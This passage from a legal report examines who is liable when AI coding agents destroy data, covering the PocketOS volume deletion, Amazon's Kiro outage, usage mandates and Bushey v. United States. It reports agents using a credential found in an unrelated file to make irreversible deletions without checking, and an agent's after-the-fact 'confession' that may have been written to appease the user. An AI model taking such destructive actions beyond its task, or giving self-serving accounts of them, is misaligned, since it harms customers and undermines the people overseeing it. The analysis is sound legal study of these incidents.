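B is the burden of the precaution, and nobody has to give up coding agents to delay a deletion by two days. The usefulness of agents is therefore irrelevant for most deletions, although *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) anticipates that AI developers will argue that it makes even large risks look small.

### Custom, standards and the "Reasonable Agent"

Juries rarely see a calculation like this one and are more likely to hear an expert describe what careful companies normally do. The relevant custom for credentials is least privilege, the principle that a credential should permit only what its holder needs to do. It is much older than AI agents, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes it in its catalogue of security controls. Some hosts make it easy to follow. Cloudflare, for example, lets customers create read-only tokens for one of its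 services and warns them not to store tokens in plain text where others can get at them. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, written in response to the PocketOS deletion, recommends limiting tokens by environment and by action, so that an everyday token can't delete anything.

This custom counts against PocketOS for where it kept the token, and against Railway for not offering tokens limited to specific actions. Railway now advises customers to choose the narrowest token that meets their needs, but the narrowest one it offers for this purpose is still fairly broad.

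Following custom isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios towed barges into a storm that weather broadcasts had forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* similarly argues that AI developers' accepted practice would have to stand up to "logical scrutiny". Railway's argument that other hosts also carry out API deletions immediately therefore carries some weight, but a court could reject it, particularly as Railway had already decided that deletions made through its website needed a delay.

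Requiring approval before irreversible acts is a newer and less settled custom. Yao notes that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already require approval for some commands, but says their makers designed these checks around technical risk. Yao wants the checks to depend on the consequences as well, and proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard with four design duties.

The maker would have to ensure that the agent describes any high-risk action beforehand and waits for a person to confirm it. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties or has serious financial or legal consequences. Deleting the PocketOS volume would have met at least the first two criteria, since it looked irreversible and affected the rental firms. Yao's duty of epistemic transparency requires the agent to show its sources and uncertainty when a person may rely on its recommendation. It fits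 this case badly because the agent made no recommendation. Runtime grounding means checking at intervals, and especially at risky moments, that the agent is still doing what the user wants. It would make sense to check when the agent picks up a token from an unrelated file. Whoever controls the agent's records would have to keep tamper-evident logs of prompts, commands, approvals and permissions.

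Yao would treat a user's informed and specific waiver of the approvals as evidence of the user's own fault, and possibly as acceptance of the risk, but wouldn't let it excuse the maker for every serious act that followed. Yao's main example is an agent that publishes false accusations about a stranger. A company that waives the checks on its own data seems to have a weaker complaint than the stranger, but its customers are in much the same position as the stranger because they never waived anything.

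Yao also compares a user who gives an agent only a goal to someone who hires an independent contractor and lets them choose the methods. On this view, liability for a dangerous method should usually fall on whoever built or deployed the agent without adequate limits. PocketOS could use this argument, since it asked for a routine task in staging and the agent chose deletion. But the agent could delete the data only because PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and PocketOS would have to justify that.

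No court appears to have adopted Yao's standard. Yao concedes that nobody has yet tested whether it works and that users may get used to clicking through the gates. Anthropic's figures on approval prompts suggest that many users already click through those prompts out of habit. A gate that appears only before irreversible acts might work better because users would see it less often.

### Later repairs, the "confession" and the logs

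A claimant in an American federal court can't use Railway's new 48-hour delay as an admission that the old arrangement was careless. As with Replit's separate databases, the court would exclude it for that purpose because courts don't want to discourage repairs. However, the rule covers only measures that a company takes after the harm. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread that sungkhum started with a question, a reply on Railway's behalf confirmed that deletions through the website had had a grace period for some time before the incident. A claimant could present that earlier grace period to a jury without mentioning the repair.

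Later statements by Railway's people may also be admissible, since a statement is not a repair. According to Crane, Cooper's first reaction was that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Cooper later told ABC News that the improvements under discussion had all been in development before the incident. He presumably meant to show that Railway takes safety seriously, but his comment also suggests that Railway knew what was missing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Railway's blog post appeared to admit some culpability. Railway's lawyers would probably argue that such a post is part of the repair and that the court should exclude it too. Courts have differed on similar arguments.

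A repair is much more useful to the next claimant, because it comes before that claimant's harm. In May 2026 a customer, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, asked for help after replacing a live volume by mistake. The reply distinguished deleting a volume, which now triggers the 48-hour delay, from wiping it, which apparently doesn't. Railway warns customers in a later guide that its volume backups don't protect against deletion of the volume. If an agent wipes someone's volume in 2027, the claimant can rely on the April 2026 repair, and Railway can rely on the clearer warning.

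The agent's "confession" received more attention than any of this. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had violated every principle it had been given. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record". But the reply has the same weakness as the Replit agent's apology, and The Daily WTF notes that the agent could list the rules because they were in the text it was working from. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can write whatever will appease the user.

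The agent's reply also proves less than Crane thinks. One of the rules it quoted prohibited destructive git commands, which act on a project's code history. Deleting a cloud volume is worse, as the agent wrote, but it isn't a git command, so the reply is poor evidence that Cursor's own instructions covered the deletion.

American hearsay rules apply to statements by people, so they may not keep the agent's reply out of court, but a judge can exclude evidence that is more likely to mislead a jury than to help it. It is safest to treat the reply as a list of things to check. Some of it, such as the wording of the rules, is easy to confirm from other records, but the only direct evidence for the supposed guess about staging may be a paragraph the agent wrote after the event. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* cautioned that some details came from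 the chatbot, and the agent's reason for deleting the volume may be one of them.

Logs from the time would be far better evidence. They could show what the agent wrote before it sent the command, which file it took the token from, whether a prompt appeared and whether anyone approved it. Railway should also have a record of the request. If a party that controlled the logs can't produce them, Yao would let the court infer that they were unfavourable to that party, or require it to prove its own case. Courts already have similar powers when someone destroys evidence. Yao goes further by treating inadequate logging as evidence of a defective design, which would give agent makers a reason to keep complete records.

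Neither these logs nor the approval settings appear to be public, and they may never be disclosed in a lawsuit. Crane wrote on 25 April that he had contacted lawyers, but no outlet appears to have reported a claim against Anysphere, Anthropic or Railway. Two days later he thanked God for the recovery and proposed to help Railway improve its tools. After the data was recovered, the remaining losses were disrupted business and a great deal of emergency work, which would be expensive to litigate and hard to value.

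In the invented example, the company was careless if the yearly chance of the $3 million loss exceeded 1 in 150, and it could have narrowed the credential for much less than the full $20,000. The engineer could have left the prompts on with almost no effort, although a court might doubt that a prompt would have stopped the command. The agent maker can fairly argue that the engineer chose to turn them off, unless a court expects some check on irreversible acts to remain in place regardless. The cloud host is most exposed to liability if, like Railway, it delayed deletions in one place and carried them out immediately in another. The claim against the model developer is the weakest, because the company would have to prove that a better-trained model would not have deleted the database.

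## Amazon's Kiro, December 2025: the employee who is told to use the agent

Jer Crane ran PocketOS and also created the token that its agent misused, so nobody had to separate an employee's fault from the employer's. In larger companies, the person running the agent is usually an employee, whose manager may have told them to use it. The clearest public example comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In mid-December 2025, engineers there let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, change a live system, and it reportedly deleted an environment, the collection of cloud resources on which a service runs. Kiro did not delete a customer database, and nobody has reported losing data.

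### Two accounts of the disruption

The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use to examine their AWS spending. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers also hadn't obtained a second person's approval, which they normally would have done. A senior AWS employee called this disruption and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

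Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, not AI. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). Amazon said the interruption was brief and affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions. It also said that its database and storage services kept working and that no customer asked about the interruption. The region was in mainland China, according to a company statement in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

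The accounts conflict less than the public argument suggests. In its reply, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and it doesn't say how long the interruption lasted. The harm that day required both the role's broad permissions and Kiro's choice to delete the environment instead of making a gentler repair. Both are causes under the "but for" test, so a court wouldn't have to choose between them. Amazon also called AI's involvement a coincidence, saying that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. That would be persuasive if engineers with the same permissions deleted live environments about as often as agents do. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

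Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The excessive permissions explain why the deletion worked, but not whether Kiro asked first or who agreed. The senior employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests that somebody had turned the requests off or approved the work in advance.

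The earlier disruption might have put Amazon on notice. Three employees told the newspaper that it involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon initially said that both incidents were user error and that the earlier one hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its published reply, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The two statements are consistent if something went wrong inside the company without disrupting AWS. An employer can learn of problems with its access controls even from a harmless failure, so a claimant would ask for Amazon's internal record of the incident.

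### What a usage mandate changes

According to the Financial Times, Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and was closely tracking adoption. It also steered them towards its own product. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors’, memo shows* describes an internal memo in which the company said it didn't plan to support additional AI development tools from outside firms. A developer could decline and Amazon could still meet an 80% target, so the target is a weaker instruction than the invented company's rule that every engineer must use the agent weekly.

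The pressure on individuals seems to have grown in 2026, when Amazon began ranking employees by how many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, they used. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon told staff the figures wouldn't count in performance reviews, but several employees believed managers were watching anyway. Some ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. One of them said the cheating had followed a complaint from management about using AI too little, according to 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*. Amazon closed the ranking on 29 May, and the Miami Herald quotes a senior executive, Dave Treadwell, asking staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". This all came after the Kiro disruption, so it is poor evidence of what the engineers felt in December.

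Other employers have given blunter orders. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, told every engineer to set up the company's AI coding assistants by the end of the week. On the Saturday, he met those who hadn't and fired the ones without a good reason. *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) also quotes a qualification that would help Coinbase in court: engineers didn't have to use the tools daily until the company had done some training. *$3 billion Remote CEO told every employee to take a five-hour AI* (Royle, 2026) reports that Remote, a payroll and recruitment company, required the training itself, and that employees who didn't take a five-hour AI course would miss expectations in their performance reviews.

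The best evidence of how a quota changes behaviour comes from a large medical device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that query counts clustered at the threshold and that 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. When the company later halved the target, total queries fell by 30%, and repeated or unrelated queries made up about 90% of the drop. Useful queries did not change significantly, and monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7%.

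While a pointless question to a chatbot wastes a few seconds, a pointless run of an agent that can reach a live database exposes the company to a deletion for no benefit. In Learned Hand's terms, the burden of avoiding such a run is close to zero, so even a very small risk is too much. If an employer learned that its staff were inventing work for an agent to meet a quota, and kept the quota, a claimant would have a good argument that the quota was careless. The argument is weaker because the study measured questions to an assistant, and engineers may be more careful about what they ask an agent to do on a live system.

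It is much harder to prove that a mandate caused a particular deletion, because most programmers need little persuading to use AI tools. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a survey by GitHub, a code-hosting company that sells an AI assistant, that found 92% of 500 American programmers at large companies already used AI coding tools. Some programmers also give up their safeguards without being told to. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes how Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code carry out changes to a website from start to finish, apparently on nobody's instructions, and lost the live database until AWS helped restore it. A defendant could say that the engineer in the invented example would have run the agent that day even without the weekly rule. The claimant would do better to challenge how the company introduced the agent, especially the access it allowed and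 the training it left out.

An employer that tells its engineers to use an agent and counts their weekly use can't plausibly claim that it didn't know they were running one, or that they were doing so for their own purposes. Whose purposes they were serving bears on whether the employer is liable to customers for an engineer's carelessness, which is the subject of *Bushey v. United States*.

### What the employee still has to do

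The Restatement (Third) of Agency summarises American law on an employee's duty to the employer. It uses "agent" for a person who acts on another's behalf, which includes an employee but not software. Section 8.08 requires an employee to act with the care, competence and diligence that people in similar positions normally exercise, subject to any agreement with the employer. Special skills raise the standard, so a senior database engineer has less excuse than a marketing assistant who has just begun using a coding agent.

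The word "normally" helps the engineer who turned off the approval prompts, since Anthropic's figures show that many other users do the same. But the employer can ask what those users normally do when the agent can reach a live database. People who bypass prompts on a disposable test machine aren't in similar circumstances, and the figures don't separate them from people who do it where the agent can reach customer records.

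An instruction to use a tool usually leaves the employee to decide how to use it. The engineer still chooses the task, the prompt settings and the files the agent can read, and can read the agent's plan. Truck drivers have to drive the company's trucks, but the law still expects them to look behind before reversing. A proposal to delete and recreate a live environment ought to make a competent engineer stop and ask what else depends on it. The invented company's weekly rule is also a poor excuse for turning off the prompts, because the engineer could have followed the rule with the prompts on.

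The excuse is much better when the instruction includes the careless step. In *Junor v McNicol*, a Scottish appeal of 1959, the House of Lords cleared a house surgeon, a junior hospital doctor, of negligence in treating a six-year-old boy's fractured arm. *House-Surgeon Following Instructions Not Negligent* (1959), the British Medical Journal's report of the case, gives the main reason in its headline. Lawyers usually cite the case for the principle that a junior may rely on a senior's instructions unless they are manifestly wrong. An engineer whose manager said to turn off the prompts, or who received a laptop with the prompts already off, could make a similar argument. A new graduate could make it more easily than the person who designed the backup system.

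The case is harder when the employer applies pressure but gives no instruction. If a manager sets a task quota that nobody could meet while reading each command, the engineer can argue that the employer in effect ordered them to skip the review. Much would depend on whether the engineer raised the problem. The Restatement requires employees to pass on important facts that they know the employer would want, and a short message saying that the quota leaves no time for review would be valuable evidence later. Saying nothing weakens the engineer's excuse, though a court should recognize that people are less likely to complain when their colleagues have just lost their jobs.

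The employee can still be liable to outsiders, because under section 7.01 of the Restatement a person who commits a tort is liable to the victim even when acting for an employer. The instruction to use the agent may show that the engineer behaved reasonably, in which case there was no tort. But if the engineer was careless, following the instruction is no defence, and any customer to whom the engineer owed a duty could sue.

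The engineer may have had little control over Kiro's access. If Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, as its employees said, an engineer who needed broad access for other work had no obvious way to give Kiro less. The engineer could perhaps have switched first to a role with fewer permissions. Whether that was reasonable to expect depends on whether such a role existed and how long it took to get, which neither account covers.

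### What the employer has to do when it requires the tool

An employer can't owe itself a duty of care, but its own carelessness reduces what it can recover from others and can make it directly liable to people outside the company. Section 7.05 of the Restatement covers harm caused by an employer's negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the people who work for it. An employer that requires employees to use an agent has more to do in these areas than one that merely permits it, because employees can't avoid the tool if they don't understand it.

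Training has to cover what makes the tool dangerous. Five hours on writing better prompts would do little for an engineer who doesn't know that an agent may take a credential from an unrelated file. After the December disruption, Amazon added staff training and required peer review for access to live systems, according to the Financial Times. It was better to train people before expecting daily use, as Coinbase planned, although the week it allowed for setting up the tools was very short.

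Limiting access is probably the most important of the employer's duties, because a company can't watch every session but can limit what any session is able to destroy. Amazon's explanation rather supports this, since if the engineer's permissions were broader than expected, nobody had checked them. The peer review that Amazon added later would slow each change somewhat, but would be far less of a burden than giving up the agent. As with the repairs at Replit and Railway, a claimant couldn't use the new requirement to prove negligence, but employees said that a second approval was already normal. More of the blame is the engineers' if they ignored a rule, and more is Amazon's if its systems let anyone using Kiro bypass it.

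A company that counts the time an agent saves may forget to allow time for reviewing its work. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they had stopped reviewing the code altogether. One anonymous remark proves little about a company of Amazon's size, but an employer can check for this risk by comparing the volume of changes with the hours available to review them.

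Objections matter because they show what the employer knew. Some Amazon employees had doubts about the company's push, and the senior employee's phrase "entirely foreseeable" would hurt Amazon in court if that person had said it to a manager before December. But the employee said it to a reporter two months later, so it is only an opinion in hindsight.

Amazon's managers put a similar warning in writing the following March, after several outages on the company's retail website. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed, among the contributing factors, new uses of generative AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon disputed much of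 the coverage, saying that only one incident had involved AI tools, that AWS had played no part, and that it had introduced no new approval requirement for engineers using AI. The note can't show what AWS knew three months earlier. But it would be strong evidence against the retail business if an agent there later deleted something important, because the company had been pressing staff to use tools whose safeguards its own managers considered unfinished.

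### Why "user error" doesn't clear the employer

Amazon was the employer, the agent maker and the cloud host in December, and "user error" is a much better defence for an agent maker or a cloud host than for an employer. An agent maker can reasonably say that its product asked for authorisation by default and that the customer changed the setting or granted too much access. A cloud host can say that it carried out a valid command. But when an employer blames user error, the user is its own employee, working on the employer's systems with permissions the employer granted.

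Amazon hasn't said who misconfigured the role. It may have been the engineer who ran Kiro, or an administrator who had never used it. If it was an administrator, the engineer may not have been careless at all, since people don't normally audit the permissions their employer gives them. Either way, the company would be responsible for its employee's mistake.

Amazon was more candid about one of the March retail incidents. Nolan reports that the company publicly said its systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have. A negligence lawyer would put it in much the same way. People make mistakes at a fairly predictable rate, and a careful employer designs its systems so that one mistake doesn't take down a service.

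English judges reached a similar result in 1952, in *Jones v Manchester Corporation*. A doctor who had been qualified for only five months gave an anaesthetic negligently, and the patient died. *Standard of care in contribution proceedings* (Luntz, 2006) recounts that the widow won damages against both the doctor and the hospital board, and each then claimed an indemnity from the other. The Court of Appeal ordered the board to bear 80% of the damages and the doctor 20%, because the board had let such an inexperienced doctor work without proper supervision. An employer that gives an untrained engineer an agent and full rights over a live system is in a similar position, although courts have been stricter about patients' lives than they are likely to be about data.

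In some cases, a defense of "user error" should largely succeed. Suppose a company trains its engineers, issues read-only credentials and keeps a backup out of reach, and one engineer copies an administrator's credential to save time. The company may still have to pay its customers for that employee's wrong, but it has a good argument that it wasn't careless itself.

### Whether the employer can recover its loss from the employee

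English law gives the employer the clearest claim against a careless employee. Martin Lister drove a lorry for the Romford Ice and Cold Storage Company. While reversing in a slaughterhouse yard, he knocked down his father, who worked for the same company. The father won £1,600 from the company, whose insurers paid and then sued the son in the company's name. In December 1956 the House of Lords decided by three votes to two that the son must repay the damages and more than £400 in costs (Commercial Motor, *Lords Reject Lorry Driver's Appeal*, 1956). Viscount Simonds held that every employment contract like Lister's contains an implied promise to work with proper care. The dissenting judges thought the employer should have made sure that insurance protected the driver. The majority ignored the insurance, following a principle that the case digest *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage Co Ltd*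 describes as nearly 200 years old.

The decision alarmed people. Lord Denning, who had dissented in the court below, thought a company that profits from a machine should bear the damage it does, even when the worker operating it makes a mistake. A month after the ruling, the Attorney-General told Parliament that the government was studying its implications (Hansard, 1957). British insurers then agreed among themselves not to bring such claims unless there had been collusion or wilful misconduct. In *Morris v Ford Motor Co* (1973), the Court of Appeal refused to let a cleaning contractor that had compensated Ford pursue the Ford employee whose carelessness had caused the accident. *Lister* remains the law, but it would be unusual for an English employer to rely on it against an engineer.

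The company in *Lister* was liable only because its driver had been careless. A company that left a full-rights credential unsecured is much closer to the hospital board in *Jones*. If such a company has paid its customers and seeks a contribution from the engineer, an English court can set whatever share it considers just. The court could probably also reduce the company's claim for its own loss, because the engineer's contractual duty of care is largely the same as the ordinary duty in negligence.

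American employers can in principle sue an employee for breach of the duty in section 8.08, but in most states the employer's own fault would reduce the award or defeat the claim. Employers seldom sue, because a typical engineer can't pay $2 million and a lawsuit would make the other engineers reluctant to touch the database again.

California makes recovery harder still. Under section 2865 of its Labor Code, an employee is liable to the employer for damage caused by a "culpable degree of negligence". The code doesn't define "culpable", so an engineer would argue that an ordinary slip isn't enough. Section 2802 requires employers to reimburse employees for necessary losses that result directly from doing their jobs or obeying the employer's directions, including reasonable legal costs. If customers sued the engineer over the deletion, the company would normally have to pay, and the weekly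 rule would help to show that the engineer was obeying a direction. An employment contract can't waive this protection.

These two California sections cover different losses. Section 2802 protects the employee mainly against claims by outsiders. In *Nicholas Laboratories v. Chen* (2011), a California appeal court held that section 2802 didn't entitle an employee to the cost of defending a suit by the employer. The engineer would therefore have to defend the company's $2 million claim under section 2865, mainly by arguing that the company was itself careless. California also tightly restricts deductions from wages, so the company couldn't simply take the money out of the engineer's pay.

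German labour courts have developed the most detailed rules, which are more generous to employees than the English ones. An employee pays nothing for slight negligence, a share for medium negligence and usually the whole loss for gross negligence or intent. The court sets the share by considering factors such as the danger of the work, the employee's position and pay, and whether the employer could have insured against the loss. The Federal Labour Court once applied these limits only to especially risky jobs, but since 1994 it has applied them to all work done for the employer's business. The employer must prove the employee's fault, and a contract can't make the rules harsher for the employee.

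In Germany, even a grossly negligent employee doesn't always have to repay the full damage. A cleaner at a medical practice, who earned €320 a month, tried to silence an alarm on an MRI scanner and pressed the button that shut down its magnet. The damage came to tens of thousands of euros. In 2010 the Federal Labour Court agreed that the cleaner had been grossly negligent but upheld an award of €3,840, a year's pay. A court would probably be less lenient with an engineer, who earns far more and should understand the system far better. But a claim for $2 million would still be many times the engineer's salary, and German judges treat such a gap as a reason to reduce the award.

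| Law | What the employee owes the employer | What limits the claim |
|---|---|---|
| American common law | Damages for failing to take the care that similar employees normally take | The employer's own fault; the employee's means |
| California | Damages for a "culpable degree of negligence" | The same, with strict limits on deductions from wages |
| England | Damages for breaking an implied promise of proper care | The employer's own fault; insurers' reluctance to sue |
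| Germany | Nothing for slight fault, a share for medium fault, usually everything for gross fault | The employee's pay, the danger of the work and the employer's own fault |

The German grades of fault seem best suited to coding agents. An employer that requires staff to use a tool that occasionally destroys things has chosen to run that risk for its own profit, much as Lord Denning said of the lorry. Employees should still have some reason to read a command before approving it, and bearing a share of the loss for medium fault gives them one without ruining anybody. The American definitions of gross negligence differ from state to state and matter more for vendors' contracts, so this report discusses them with *Delta v. CrowdStrike*.

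### Dismissal is a separate matter

An employer that can't recover its money from an employee can often still dismiss them. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for almost any legal reason without proving negligence or loss. The same rule lets an employer dismiss someone for refusing to use the agent, as Coinbase did. The engineer may therefore lose the job either for refusing to run the agent or for running it badly, though the question of repayment arises only if they ran it badly.

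In July 2026, 26 former Meta employees sued over a round of layoffs, alleging that the company had ranked staff partly by their AI token usage and that this disadvantaged people who were disabled or on protected leave. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta’s Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* reports that Meta denies this and says that people made the decisions. The suit isn't about safety, but if usage figures can affect who keeps a job, an engineer's claim to have felt compelled to use the agent becomes more believable.

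English and German employers have less freedom to dismiss. An English employer generally needs a fair reason and a fair procedure once the employee has served long enough to qualify for protection, and one careless act justifies dismissal without notice only if it is very serious. A German employer covered by the dismissal protection statute would usually have to give a warning first. In either country, an employer that had set the quota but not provided the training would find the dismissal harder to defend. The company's customers also couldn't treat a dismissal as proof that the engineer was negligent.

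In the invented example, the weekly rule doesn't excuse the engineer, who could have obeyed it with the approval prompts on. The engineer's mistake doesn't clear the company either, because the company made the agent compulsory and left a credential with full rights where the agent could find it. If a court divided the blame as in *Jones*, the engineer would owe 20% of the company's $2 million loss, or $400,000, which is more than most engineers could pay. A German court would probably award much less, and a California court might award nothing if it considered the lapse too ordinary to be "culpable". The company could probably dismiss the engineer in most American states, but it should expect to bear nearly all of its own loss unless a vendor pays.

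## Bushey v. United States: when the employer answers for the employee's use of an agent

The customers would do better to sue the company, since the engineer probably can't pay them their $1 million. They could try to prove that the company was itself careless, as Amazon arguably was over Kiro's permissions, but under *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer") they need only show that the engineer wronged them within the scope of employment. That scope covers conduct tied closely enough to the job for the employer to be liable for it. *Bushey v. United States*, a case about a drunken sailor, is one of the best-known American decisions on how far it extends.

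### The sailor and the drydock

In March 1963 the Coast Guard ship *Tamaroa* was being overhauled in a floating drydock in Brooklyn owned by Ira S. Bushey & Sons. The crew still lived aboard and reached the ship by walking along the top of the dock's wall. Shortly after midnight on 14 March, a seaman named Lane returned drunk from shore leave. On the wall he turned three large wheels about twenty times each, which opened valves and let water into the tanks on one side of the dock. Once aboard, he told a crewmate that he had "turned some valves", but the crewmate thought he was joking. When Lane spoke to the man on engineering watch, the man cut him off and walked away. About forty minutes after Lane came aboard, the ship slid off its blocks and fell against the dock's wall.

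Nobody found out why Lane did it. Bushey claimed $750,000 from the government for the dock, and the government claimed twice as much from Bushey for the ship. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States*, the trial judge, Weinstein (1967), found that better supervision by the officers probably wouldn't have stopped Lane, and that the engineering watch's inattention hadn't legally caused the damage. The government still had to pay, because Lane was its employee and had acted within the scope of his employment.

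### Purpose and characteristic risk

That last finding was the difficult one. Under the older test in the Restatement (Second) of Agency, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability*, an employee's act is within the scope of employment only if it is the kind of thing the employee is there to do, happens at roughly the authorised time and place, and is at least partly meant to serve the employer. Lane had no such purpose. The Coast Guard gained nothing from a flooded drydock, and nobody could explain how even a drunk man might have thought otherwise. Weinstein observed that judges in similar cases had "stretched far" to find some motive of serving the employer when the employee had simply lost his temper.

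On appeal in 1968, Judge Henry Friendly no longer required the sailor to have had a motive to serve his employer. In the passage that later judges quote most, he wrote that it would be unfair to let a business disown "accidents which may fairly be said to be characteristic of its activities". Sailors drink on leave, and the government had arranged for these sailors to cross a drydock it didn't own to get back to their ship. It was foreseeable that one of them would damage the dock, so it didn't matter that nobody could have foreseen that he would do it by turning the wheels.

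Friendly also gave examples of where liability would stop. If Lane had set fire to the bar, or had caused an accident in the street on his way back, the government would not have been liable, because its activities didn't make such accidents more likely than they are in the community at large. Nor would it have been liable if Lane had recognised Bushey's security guard as his wife's lover and shot him, because that would have been a matter of Lane's domestic life. Friendly rightly admitted that the rule "lacks sharp contours", but his examples are a useful guide to its limits.

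The two judges disagreed about why the employer should pay. Weinstein stressed that an employer can select, train and insure its workers, while the victim can do little about them. Friendly doubted that making shipowners pay would prevent many accidents, because the drydock's owner was the one who could put locks on the valves. According to his notes, most modern drydocks already had them. This disagreement largely disappears when an AI agent deletes customer records, because the customers have no comparable precaution to take. The company chose the engineer and the agent and could have limited the credential's access, so both judges' reasons favour making it pay.

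Not all courts adopted Friendly's test. In *Taber v. Maine* (1995), the same court held the government liable for a sailor who got drunk on his base in Guam, drove off it and badly injured another serviceman on the way back. Judge Calabresi wrote that the older view was "in hasty retreat, if not rout", but that was premature. The First Circuit, another federal appeals court, noted in 2000 that courts were still split over whether the employee must have meant to serve the employer. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) keeps a version of the requirement: an act is outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

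### The engineer's carelessness as the employer's problem

For most deletions the split won't matter. The engineer in the invented example was doing a routine task for the company with a tool it required. Turning off the prompts was careless, but it was still a way of doing that task, which satisfies either test. The weekly rule makes the company's position worse. Weinstein pointed out that the crew had stayed aboard the *Tamaroa* at the government's own request, and that the government couldn't insist on putting its men where they could do great damage and then disclaim responsibility for them. A company that insists on its engineers running an agent within reach of the live database will have the same trouble disclaiming responsibility.

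Weinstein's second ground was that Lane failed to report the danger properly. Even if Lane had been off duty on the wall, he was a member of the crew once he came aboard, and a crew member who knows of a danger has to report it promptly and clearly. Lane only mumbled about valves, and he didn't turn the wheels back when he passed them on his way ashore. Similarly, an engineer who notices that an agent has deleted something, and says nothing while the cloud host's recovery period runs out, has committed a second wrong. The company would be liable for that silence too, regardless of how the deletion happened.

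The law has long rejected employers' common assumption that a written prohibition protects them when an employee breaks it. Under the older Restatement, a forbidden act, or an authorised act done in a forbidden way, may still be within the scope of employment. A policy against turning off the prompts would therefore help the company discipline the engineer but would do little to protect it from customers' claims.

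The case is harder, though usually not much harder, when the company never approved the agent. The older Restatement lists factors for courts to consider, including whether such employees commonly do what this one did, whether the employer had reason to expect it, how far the employee departed from the normal method, and whether the employer supplied the instrument that caused the harm. A company could argue that it didn't supply the agent, but the customers would reply that it supplied the credential and that by late 2026 any software company should expect some of its engineers to use tools they chose themselves. If the engineer was using the agent to do the company's work, the customers should win this argument.

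The case for holding the employer liable would be even stronger if managers knew what employees were doing and did nothing. In *Christensen v. Swenson*, which Open Casebook also reprints, a security guard at a Utah steel plant drove across the road for a cup of soup during a short paid break and hit a motorcycle on the way back. The lower courts held that the trip was outside the scope of her employment. The Utah Supreme Court sent the question to a jury, partly because her employer knew that guards went to that café and had never disciplined anyone for it. Many companies similarly know that their employees use unapproved AI tools and do nothing about it.

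An employer has a defence when the employee was on a private errand. In *Miller v. Reiman-Wuerth Company*, a Wyoming carpenter left a building site with permission, drove his own car to the bank to deposit his pay cheque, and was in a collision on the way back. The court held that his employer was not liable, and rejected the argument that the errand made him a happier and therefore a better employee. An engineer who runs an agent on a personal project over lunch looks rather like the carpenter. But the carpenter's job did not make his car more dangerous to others. If the personal project is on a work laptop, and the agent finds and uses the company's credential there, the company's business has created a risk to its customers that ordinary hobbyists don't pose. A court that follows Friendly might well hold the company liable.

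| What the engineer did | Purpose test | Friendly's test |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the required agent with the prompts off | Within the scope | Within the scope |
| Used a banned agent for the company's work | Usually within | Usually within |
| Ran an agent on a personal project that reached the company's credential | Probably outside | Arguable |
| Told an agent to delete the data out of spite | Outside | Arguable, if the grudge was about work |

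English law is clearer about employees who act out of spite. In 2014 an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, who resented a disciplinary warning, put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons wasn't liable, even though his job had given him the data, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not his employer's business. An English company would still be liable for an engineer who was merely careless.

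### Whether the agent itself can be the servant

So far we have treated the engineer as the servant, the old legal word for an employee, and the AI agent as a tool the engineer used badly. A claimant might prefer to treat the AI agent as the servant, especially if no human did anything wrong.

The Restatement (Third) of Agency is against this. Under its commentary, computer programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and a malfunction has the same legal consequences as the malfunction of any other instrument, even if neither the designer nor the user anticipated it. On this view, a court looks for a person whose carelessness caused the harm. It has no more reason to ask whether the agent acted within the scope of its employment than to ask that about a forklift. The words "at present" leave room for this position to change, and the commentary dates from 2006,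 when programs did much less on their own.

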